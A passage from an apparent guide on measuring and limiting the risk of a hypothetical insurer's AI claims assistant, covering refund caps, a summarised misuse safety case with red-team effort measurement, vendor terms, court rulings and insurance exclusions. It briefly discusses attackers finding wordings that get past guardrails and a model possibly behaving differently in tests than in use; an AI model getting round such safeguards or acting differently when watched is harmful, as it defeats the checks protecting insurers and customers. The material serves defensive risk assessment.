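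An expected loss is an average over many months, so it doesn't show how much could be lost in a single weekend if someone found a wording that gets past the guardrail. Using it 500 times would cost £1 million. To judge how likely this is, the insurer needs the adaptive testers' results rather than the fixed test's.

The insurer can plan on the best estimate for small, frequent losses, because good and bad months roughly cancel out. It should use the high estimate if one event could injure someone or ruin the company.

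### Limits enforced outside the model

Suppose the payment software refuses any refund above £50 from the assistant's account. The expected loss falls to

45 × £50 = £2,250 a month

although the guardrails miss exactly as many requests as before. Even the high estimate is only about £4,900. The limit also removes the uncertainty about the average loss, because software now fixes the maximum.

The £2,250 figure is right only if people don't change their behaviour because of the limit. Someone who wants £2,000 could ask for 40 refunds of £50, so the insurer also needs a limit of one automatic refund per customer per month. A daily cap of £2,000 across all customers protects the insurer against a group using many accounts.

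Larger refunds go to staff, who make mistakes too. If all 45 people asked staff for the full £2,000, and staff wrongly approved 30% of the requests, the insurer would lose £27,000. The team therefore can't claim that the limit has saved the whole difference between £90,000 and £2,250. The limit also makes honest customers wait longer. If 2,000 legitimate refunds a month exceed £50 and each takes six minutes, staff spend 200 hours a month on work that the assistant could have done.

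The team can look for other limits by listing everything the assistant is permitted to do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides a system's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may make, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Some limits on data prevent a harm altogether. If the assistant's account can open only the records of the customer who has logged in, the assistant can't reveal anyone else's. Other limits, such as a day's delay before a change to a claim takes effect, leave time to intervene.

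Nothing like the £50 cap can limit the harm from dangerous advice, because one wrong sentence can cause it as soon as someone reads it. Suppose 200 customers a month ask whether it is safe to turn the gas or electricity back on after a flood. The insurer tests 300 such questions and gets no dangerous answers, so its best estimate of the rate might be zero, but the 95% upper bound is 1%, or two dangerous answers a month. At that upper bound, if one in 100 dangerous answers led to a serious injury, someone would be seriously injured about every four years.

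The insurer could instead answer these questions with a fixed message that gives the emergency number. But a guard model would have to recognise the questions and would miss some, so the insurer would have to test this guardrail too.

### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't increase that risk above a numerical threshold, such as a number of expected deaths a year. It rests on three others:

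1. The assistant can increase the risk that far only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
2. If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

Red-team results support the second claim. The developer gives testers a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets answered and how long it takes. It doesn't ban their accounts during this test, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, a separate team measures how much time a real user would lose to a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals.

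The developer then converts time into risk, on the assumption that safeguards slow people down without changing what they ask for:

P_after(r/Q + E(r)) = P_before(r/Q)

P_before and P_after are a novice's chances of success after a given amount of time, without and with safeguards. Q is the number of requests the novice makes per hour with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 100 hours with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and the safeguards add 300 hours, for a total of 400. If half of those who try would spend 100 hours but only one in 20 would spend 400, the safeguards reduce the number of people who reach that chance of success to a tenth of what it was.

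Experts estimate how many people try to cause harm each year, how long they persist and how much damage each success does. The developer multiplies these estimates to get the expected harm with the assistant, then subtracts the harm expected without it. The result depends heavily on the estimates. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and in the written case "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several claims, including that the model errs on the side of caution.

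The second claim also assumes that the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise. Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month figure is arbitrary. To check whether a month is short enough, the developer simulates the sudden failure of all its safeguards. In the example, the risk then takes three months to exceed the threshold, because a novice needs weeks or months to complete an attempt. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days, and leave those as an open problem.

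A forbidden refund takes a minute, so the insurer can't borrow the month. It can calculate its own limit:

longest correction time = largest tolerable loss ÷ largest possible loss per day

If an organisation can tolerate a loss of £10,000 and its software stops refunds at £2,000 a day, it has five days to notice and fix a failure. Without the daily limit, it can't count on having any time to fix the failure before losses exceed £10,000.

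The insurer can reuse the structure of the argument, the records of testers' effort, and the rule of testing both before launch and continuously afterwards. It can also copy the example developer's practice of paying testers well for success and hiring people with no stake in the company. For fraud, the insurer may have better inputs than the developer, because its claims records show how often people attempt it and how much they take.

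The insurer can't supply other parts. It has no version of the model without trained refusals to compare against, and no evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It also can't promise that the safeguards will stay in place, because its vendor can change the filter or the model at any time, whereas the example developer controls its own safeguards. The insurer's version of the third claim therefore has to rely on the daily test cases and version logs, which detect a change but don't prevent it.

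### What vendors' contracts cover

If a safeguard fails, the deployer usually bears most of the loss. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate or error-free. The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use and whether a person should review them. Anthropic will defend customers against claims that their paid use infringed someone's intellectual property. For most other losses, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits.

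Suppose the insurer pays £4,000 a month for its model. It could recover at most £48,000, and only if it first showed that the vendor was liable. That would cover about 16 days of losses at £90,000 a month.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, the indemnity for outputs also covers intellectual property claims. A customer can lose it by disabling, ignoring or not using relevant filtering or safety features, so a team should check the contract before switching off a filter to reduce wrongful blocks. For features that act on a customer's behalf, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for setting limits, overseeing the work and paying for any transactions.

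These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. A filter from another vendor has its own contract, and the insurer should ask that vendor to include its 95% detection rate in it, with the threshold and kind of traffic the rate applies to. If the vendor won't commit to the figure, the insurer should not rely on it either.

### Courts and legislation

In the best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada ordered the airline to pay a small sum, CA$812.02. A passenger had bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly told them they could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

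A German judgment from May 2026 is more relevant to guardrails. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify because its chatbot had described two doctors as specialists, a qualification they didn't have. After the complaint, Aesthetify added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated this easy fix as proof that the company controlled its chatbot, and added that Aesthetify could reasonably have prevented the false answers before launching it.

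The court also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes. It didn't decide whether a company is liable for answers that a user provokes with leading questions, which matters for any product that faces deliberate attack. The judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, describe a similar German ruling from June, which held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), found no comparable decision in the United States. It suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable (liable however careful they were) for what their chatbots tell customers. The Canadian decision only partly supports this, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, which a company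 with good test records might have been able to show.

All three cases concern false statements, and none decides who is liable when a guardrail misses a fraudulent request or a dangerous answer. In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's text of the *California Code, Civil Code*. It can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. A deployer will struggle to call its guardrail's misses unforeseeable if it has measured them, though it may look careless if it never did.

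The EU's AI Act requires deployers of systems it classes as high-risk to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not a home insurer's claims assistant. The insurer may therefore have none of these duties even if it sells in the EU.

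The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as a manufacturer, so a toymaker selling an AI bear in the EU could be liable even if another company supplied the model. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, such as a refund the chatbot was not allowed to grant. Courts have yet to settle how far it applies to a chatbot's bad advice.

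### What underwriters exclude

A deployer can insure some of the remaining risk, but underwriters are narrowing what they cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, released exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), one removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The underwriter Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. As of July 2026, nobody knew how many underwriters would adopt such wording.

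A policy that never mentions AI may still cover it. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, warns that underwriters are also removing cover by changing definitions and application questions, which a customer may not notice until it makes a claim. Cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover, but they weren't designed for harm from an AI system's outputs. Policies that explicitly cover AI exist but aren't yet common. The insurer should ask its own underwriter about each of its most likely losses separately, because a forbidden refund, a leaked record and an injured customer may fall under three different policies.

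Underwriters could in principle reduce over-trust. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists their tools, which include charging riskier customers more, monitoring customers, making cover depend on safety practices, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that underwriters only sometimes reduce harm overall.

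Fenwick reports closer scrutiny of customers that use AI, but neither it nor Carrier Management reports an underwriter asking for a measured miss rate. A deployer should volunteer one. If a deployer's own test found 85% but it puts the vendor's 95% on an application form, the underwriter has a reason to dispute a later claim.

### Launching with known misses

The insurer knows that about 45 forbidden refunds a month will get through. That alone isn't a reason to cancel the feature, because staff make forbidden refunds too. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm expected without the assistant from the harm expected with it, and the insurer should do the same. If staff now pay out £3,000 a month in forbidden refunds of £50 or less, an assistant that pays out £2,250 is an improvement. Honest customers also get small refunds immediately, even at night, and launching with low limits gives the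 insurer real requests to test on, which it can't get any other way.

However, comparing the assistant with staff can make it look safer than it is. A fraudster can try the assistant hundreds of times in a night, and wording that works once may work for everyone who copies it. Withdrawing a feature also gets harder once customers depend on it, and by then the team may regard the misses as normal. If a cheap fix was available before launch, the Hamm judgment suggests that a court may ask why the company didn't use it.

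The decision also depends on who would be harmed. The insurer loses its own money on a forbidden refund, so it can reasonably accept that risk in return for lower costs. But a customer who follows dangerous advice about gas never agreed to take a risk. On these figures, the insurer should launch refunds with all three limits and answer questions about gas and electricity with the emergency text instead of the model's advice.

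### The launch record

The executive signs a one-page record before launch. Each claim has its own column, so that strong evidence for one can't hide weak evidence for another.

| | Refunds | Gas and electrical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Forbidden refunds cost under £5,000 in an ordinary month and never more than £2,000 a day | At most 1% of safety questions get an answer from the model instead of the emergency text |
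| Evidence | 36 of 400 forbidden requests got through the whole product; the payment software refused every test payment above the limits | None of 300 test questions got an answer from the model; the 95% upper bound is 1%, or two a month |
| Date | Tested 1 December 2026; lapses if the filter, judge, main model or a threshold changes | Tested 2 December 2026; lapses on the same changes |
| Untested conditions | Handwritten letters; groups using many accounts | Photographs of damage; questions in Spanish |
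| Owner | Head of claims | Head of customer safety |
| Result that stops the feature | Any automatic refund above £50, or the daily total reached twice in a week | One confirmed dangerous answer |

The results that trigger a stop have to be ones the insurer will see promptly. "Losses above £5,000 a month" would be a poor trigger, because investigators may take months to identify a forbidden refund. The daily refund total would be better, because the payment software records it immediately.

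Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before launch. For the insurer, that means having the head of claims switch off refunds on the test copy without warning, and timing how long payments take to stop. If that takes until the next working day, a failure on a Friday evening could cost three days' refunds, or £6,000, and the executive should know that before signing.
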